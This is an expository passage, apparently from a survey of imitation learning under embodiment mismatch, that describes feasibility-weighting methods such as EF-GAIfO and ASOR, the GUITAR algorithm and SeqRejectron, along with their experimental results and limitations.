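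The tracking-policy approach scores each demonstration once, before imitation begins. *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch* proposes EF-GAIfO, which instead gives each transition its own weight and updates these weights throughout training.

It trains a variational autoencoder to compress and reconstruct the transitions that the robot has made. The autoencoder should reconstruct a demonstrated transition well if the robot has made similar ones, and badly otherwise. For each state variable, the method takes the larger of the squared errors in s and s', and averages these over the variables to get an error e. The weight is

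f(s,s') = (τ_high − e) / (τ_high − τ_low), limited to between 0 and 1

so a transition counts fully if its error is below τ_low and not at all if it is above τ_high. The discriminator's objective becomes

max over D: 𝔼ᴱ[f(s,s') log D(s,s')] + 𝔼ᴸ[log(1 − D(s,s'))]

and the policy's reward is −log(1 − D), as in some versions of GAIL. The best discriminator is fρᴱ / (fρᴱ + ρᴸ), which gives a reward of log(1 + fρᴱ/ρᴸ). If both agents make a transition equally often, it earns 0.69 at full weight, 0.10 at a weight of 0.1 and nothing at a weight of zero.

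In the first tests, a point had to move eight metres to a goal without exceeding a speed limit. One dataset mixed slow and fast demonstrations along nearly the same path, and only the slow ones respected the limit. Another contained five paths, of which two were feasible. Each method had 20 training runs per dataset, with ten attempts at the task after each. The success rates were:

| Demonstrations | EF-GAIfO | WGAIfO | GAIfO |
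|---|---|---|---|
| One path, two speeds | 90% | 20% | 15% |
| Five paths, two feasible | 100% | 20% | 50% |

WGAIfO learns weights that are meant to identify poor demonstrations but do not account for feasibility. The spread of the scores suggests that each training run of GAIfO and EF-GAIfO either succeeded or failed completely, so EF-GAIfO's 90 per cent probably means that 18 of 20 runs learned the task. An attempt ended as soon as the point broke the speed limit, so copying a fast demonstration led to failure. Unweighted imitation might reduce performance less for a robot whose motors reached their maximum speed without ending the attempt.

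The second test used a four-legged robot that had to walk to an object and pick it up with a gripper. People recorded 30 demonstrations with a hand-held device and deliberately included fast reaches and steep tilts that the robot might be unable to copy. The policy set the robot's speed, tilt and grip, while a separately trained controller moved its legs. In simulation, with the object in random positions, EF-GAIfO succeeded in 86 per cent of attempts, GAIfO in 35 per cent and WGAIfO in 26 per cent. On the real robot, EF-GAIfO succeeded in 30 of 40 attempts, while GAIfO and WGAIfO each succeeded in 6 of 40. GAIfO tended to misalign the gripper, while WGAIfO tilted the body so far that the gripper hit the ground.

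This is unusually direct evidence for feasibility weighting because it comes from human movements and a real robot, whereas most of this literature makes small adjustments to simulated bodies. However, the weights reflect only the robot's own movements, not terrain or obstacles, so a movement that is feasible on open ground gets a high weight even if a wall now blocks it.

### States that are reachable under all the dynamics

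ASOR, a method by Xue and colleagues, restricts the target in a different setting, where the data come from several environments and include the task reward. It aims to match only "globally accessible" states, which are those that some policy can visit in every environment. In the lava world, for example, this would leave out squares that lava sometimes covers.

ASOR has no direct test of accessibility. It sorts each batch of training data by two measures:

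- The estimated value of the state, meaning the task reward that the agent can expect from there. High-value states are more likely to be on a good policy's route.
- An estimate of how often agents visit the state. In small environments this comes from several learned models of the dynamics, which tend to agree about the next state where data are plentiful. In large ones it comes from the error in predicting a fixed random network, the technique behind RED.

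States that rank high on both measures go into one set and the rest into another. A discriminator ω(s) learns to recognise the first set, and the agent trains on the reward r(s,a,s') + λ log ω(s). Because ASOR works by modifying the reward, it can be added to most reinforcement-learning algorithms.

Frequent visits are only a rough sign of global accessibility. For example, if three environments contribute equal amounts of data, a state where agents spend 3 per cent of their time in two environments but which they cannot enter in the third has an overall share of 2 per cent. A state that takes up 1 per cent of their time in all three has an overall share of 1 per cent. Only the second state meets the definition of global accessibility, but a visit count over the pooled data ranks it below the first.

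In one experiment, the agents learned from recorded data for three simulated bodies under normal dynamics, triple body mass and ten times the normal density of the surrounding medium. MAPLE, an algorithm for changing dynamics, averaged 0.36 alone, 0.40 with SRPO and 0.45 with ASOR. On Walker2d, though, ASOR averaged only 0.28, compared with 0.36 for CQL, which makes no allowance for changing dynamics. SRPO, the same group's earlier method, assumes equal accessibility. ASOR's advantage over SRPO was largest on the hopper (0.58 against 0.47) and almost absent on HalfCheetah (0.50 against 0.49). Xue and colleagues found a similar pattern when the agents trained by interaction. Their explanation is that HalfCheetah cannot fall over, so changing its dynamics makes few states inaccessible.

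Both measures contributed to the result. The overall average fell from 0.45 to 0.40 without the values and to 0.39 without the visit estimates. The average fell to 0.34 when Xue and colleagues sorted the states at random.

ASOR was also tested in an obstacle-race game, with agents trained on ten maps where trampolines differ in height and direction. It raised the success rate only from 36.1 per cent with plain PPO to 38.7 per cent, but it cut the rate of unnecessary jumps by more than half. Unnecessary jumps are the kind of mistake the method should prevent, since jumping is useful on some maps and wastes time on others.

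ASOR needs the task reward to define its objective and to estimate which states are valuable, so it cannot replace f-IRL or I2L when demonstrations are the only source of information about the task.

### When "not yet visited" looks like "unreachable"

The main difficulty with learning feasibility from experience is that a robot at the start of training has done very little. EF-GAIfO's average weights in the point-mass tests show this clearly:

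| Demonstrated transitions | After 100 rounds | After 3,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Two speeds, feasible | 0.14 | 0.92 |
| Two speeds, infeasible | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Five paths, feasible | 0.15 | 0.72 |
| Five paths, infeasible | 0.004 | 0.07 |

After 100 rounds, even feasible transitions had low weights on average. The high weights covered only the part of the route the point had already explored, so at this stage the weights reflected where the point had been as much as which transitions were feasible.

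This weighting can discard the hard but necessary part of a task. Suppose a robot can already walk to an object but has never lifted one. The autoencoder reconstructs the demonstrated lifts badly, so they get a weight of zero. The discriminator then gives no reward for lifting, so the robot is not trained to lift and the weight stays at zero.

A small positive weight is much less harmful than a weight of zero. If lifting makes up 10 per cent of the demonstrator's transitions and 0.1 per cent of the learner's, ρᴱ/ρᴸ is 100. At a weight of 0.05, the reward from an optimal discriminator is log(1 + 5) = 1.79, more than twice the 0.69 for a transition with a weight of 1 that both agents make equally often. The robot would still have to lift the object by chance to discover this reward.

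EF-GAIfO loosens the thresholds during training by setting them from a percentile of the reconstruction errors on the demonstrations and gradually raising that percentile. Some demonstrated transitions therefore always count, however inexperienced the robot is, and harder ones start to count later.

Loosening the thresholds also admits infeasible transitions. In the five-path test, three-fifths of the demonstrations were infeasible. If all the demonstrations contain similar numbers of transitions, the average weights imply that infeasible ones made up about 3 per cent of the weighted target after 100 rounds and 13 per cent after 3,000. The gap between the average weights of feasible and infeasible transitions widened during training, but their ratio fell from more than 40 to about 10. Loosening the thresholds further could bring back the original problem, and the right place to stop depends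 on how much of the data is infeasible, which the designer usually doesn't know.

Deliberate exploration tests more directly whether the learner can reach a state. Cao and colleagues reward a tracking policy for approaching each demonstrated state, so a low weight means that the policy was trained to follow the demonstration and failed. This is better evidence that the state is unreachable than if the learner had never been trained to reach it. But the failure may still come from the training rather than the learner's body, especially if the task includes a difficult movement that needs more practice than the tracking stage allows.

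Żołna and colleagues let the learner explore without supervision in some runs. Their environments give a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for failing. At the start of each run, the algorithm switches off the imitation reward with a probability equal to the learner's recent success rate, and gives the policy an input showing whether the reward is off. A beginner therefore imitates nearly all the time, while a competent learner mostly pursues the goal in its own way. When the learner had extra moves that the demonstrator lacked, this method cut the number of steps to the goal by about 15 per cent. It did not help learners stuck below a 5 per cent success rate, because the imitation reward was rarely switched off for them.

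Many exploration methods reward states where the random-network prediction is poor, because these states are unfamiliar. ASOR instead steers the agent away from them. This is sensible when the data cover all the environments well, but it could discourage a new agent from practising a rare but necessary skill.

A model of the robot's dynamics could in principle separate the two cases, because it can predict the results of movements the robot has never tried. Takahashi and colleagues use such a model in FABCO. However, its predictions are least reliable in unfamiliar states, which are the ones in question.

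### When every demonstration is infeasible

Weighting can only favor some of the existing demonstrations over others. If the corridor data contain only jumps from A to C, the formula of Cao and colleagues uses the best score among those jumps as its reference, so the best-tracked jump gets a weight of 1. EF-GAIfO's percentiles are also relative. Neither method can be used to detect that the whole dataset is out of reach, and a discriminator on transitions can still distinguish the learner's steps from the demonstrated jumps.

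The learner then has to settle for the best imitation it can manage. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* defines this as the policy that solves

min over π in Π: max over r in ℛ: J(demonstrator, r) − J(π, r)

Π contains the policies the learner can carry out, and ℛ contains the rewards that might describe the task. The solution is the policy in Π with the smallest worst-case shortfall relative to the demonstrator across the rewards in ℛ. By choosing ℛ, the designer chooses how to measure mismatch. If ℛ contains every state reward whose slope is at most 1, the worst-case shortfall is the Wasserstein distance between the state distributions, divided by 1 − γ. If ℛ contains every state reward between 0 and 1, total variation distance replaces the Wasserstein distance.

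Better training cannot remove all of the shortfall. For runs of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, and with unlimited demonstrations, the paper proves that it is at most

Hε_Π + H²ε + H√(ln|ℛ| / n)

The last two terms shrink as the policy search becomes more accurate (a smaller ε) and as the number n of reward updates grows, but the first does not. Roughly, ε_Π measures how much more an unrestricted choice of action could gain in the demonstrator's states than any policy in Π could, under the worst reward. The highest possible return is H, so the bound is informative only if ε_Π is below 1. The theory also assumes that both agents share one environment and that only the learner's policies are limited, which only partly captures a change in dynamics.

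The paper cites a lower bound from Jia and colleagues, who constructed environments in which the number of queries a learner needs to find the best imitation can double with every additional time step. This holds even if the learner can ask how good any action would be for the demonstrator. Practical methods therefore need structure or extra data that narrows the search.

GUITAR, the paper's algorithm, chooses where training runs begin so that states the learner cannot reach carry less weight. Earlier methods speed up learning by starting some runs in demonstrated states, but practice there is wasted if the learner can never reach those states on its own. GUITAR can instead start runs in states visited by another agent with the learner's abilities, while still computing the reward by comparing the learner with the demonstrator.

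In one test, a simulated ant had to cross a maze in which a barrier blocked the demonstrated route. GUITAR was the only interactive method to solve it. Starting runs in the demonstrator's states and always starting at the entrance both failed. In another test, the learner's limb lengths and joint ranges differed from the demonstrator's, and GUITAR learned faster than standard inverse reinforcement learning.

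These results depend on extra data. In the main experiments, the starting states came from an optimal policy for the learner's own body, which a designer would not normally have. In theory, data from any feasible behaviour is enough if it covers the states the best feasible policy would visit. Records of a similar robot doing the task clumsily might meet this requirement, but a new kind of robot may have no such records.

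The learner can also stop when imitation becomes unreliable. Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, propose SeqRejectron, which keeps a small set of policies that all fit the demonstrations from the training environment. In a new environment, the learner acts until these policies disagree on what to do, then stops. For deterministic policies, Goel and colleagues prove that the learner will rarely stop in the training environment and that, in the new one, it will do nearly as well as the demonstrator until it stops.

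SeqRejectron needs recordings of the demonstrator's actions in the training environment and of the same demonstrator's states in the new one. The demonstrator must therefore be able to act under the new dynamics, and the learner must be able to take the same actions. The method suits a self-driving car that enters an unfamiliar city and can hand control back to a person, but it doesn't help determine whether the three-joint arm should attempt a seven-joint movement.
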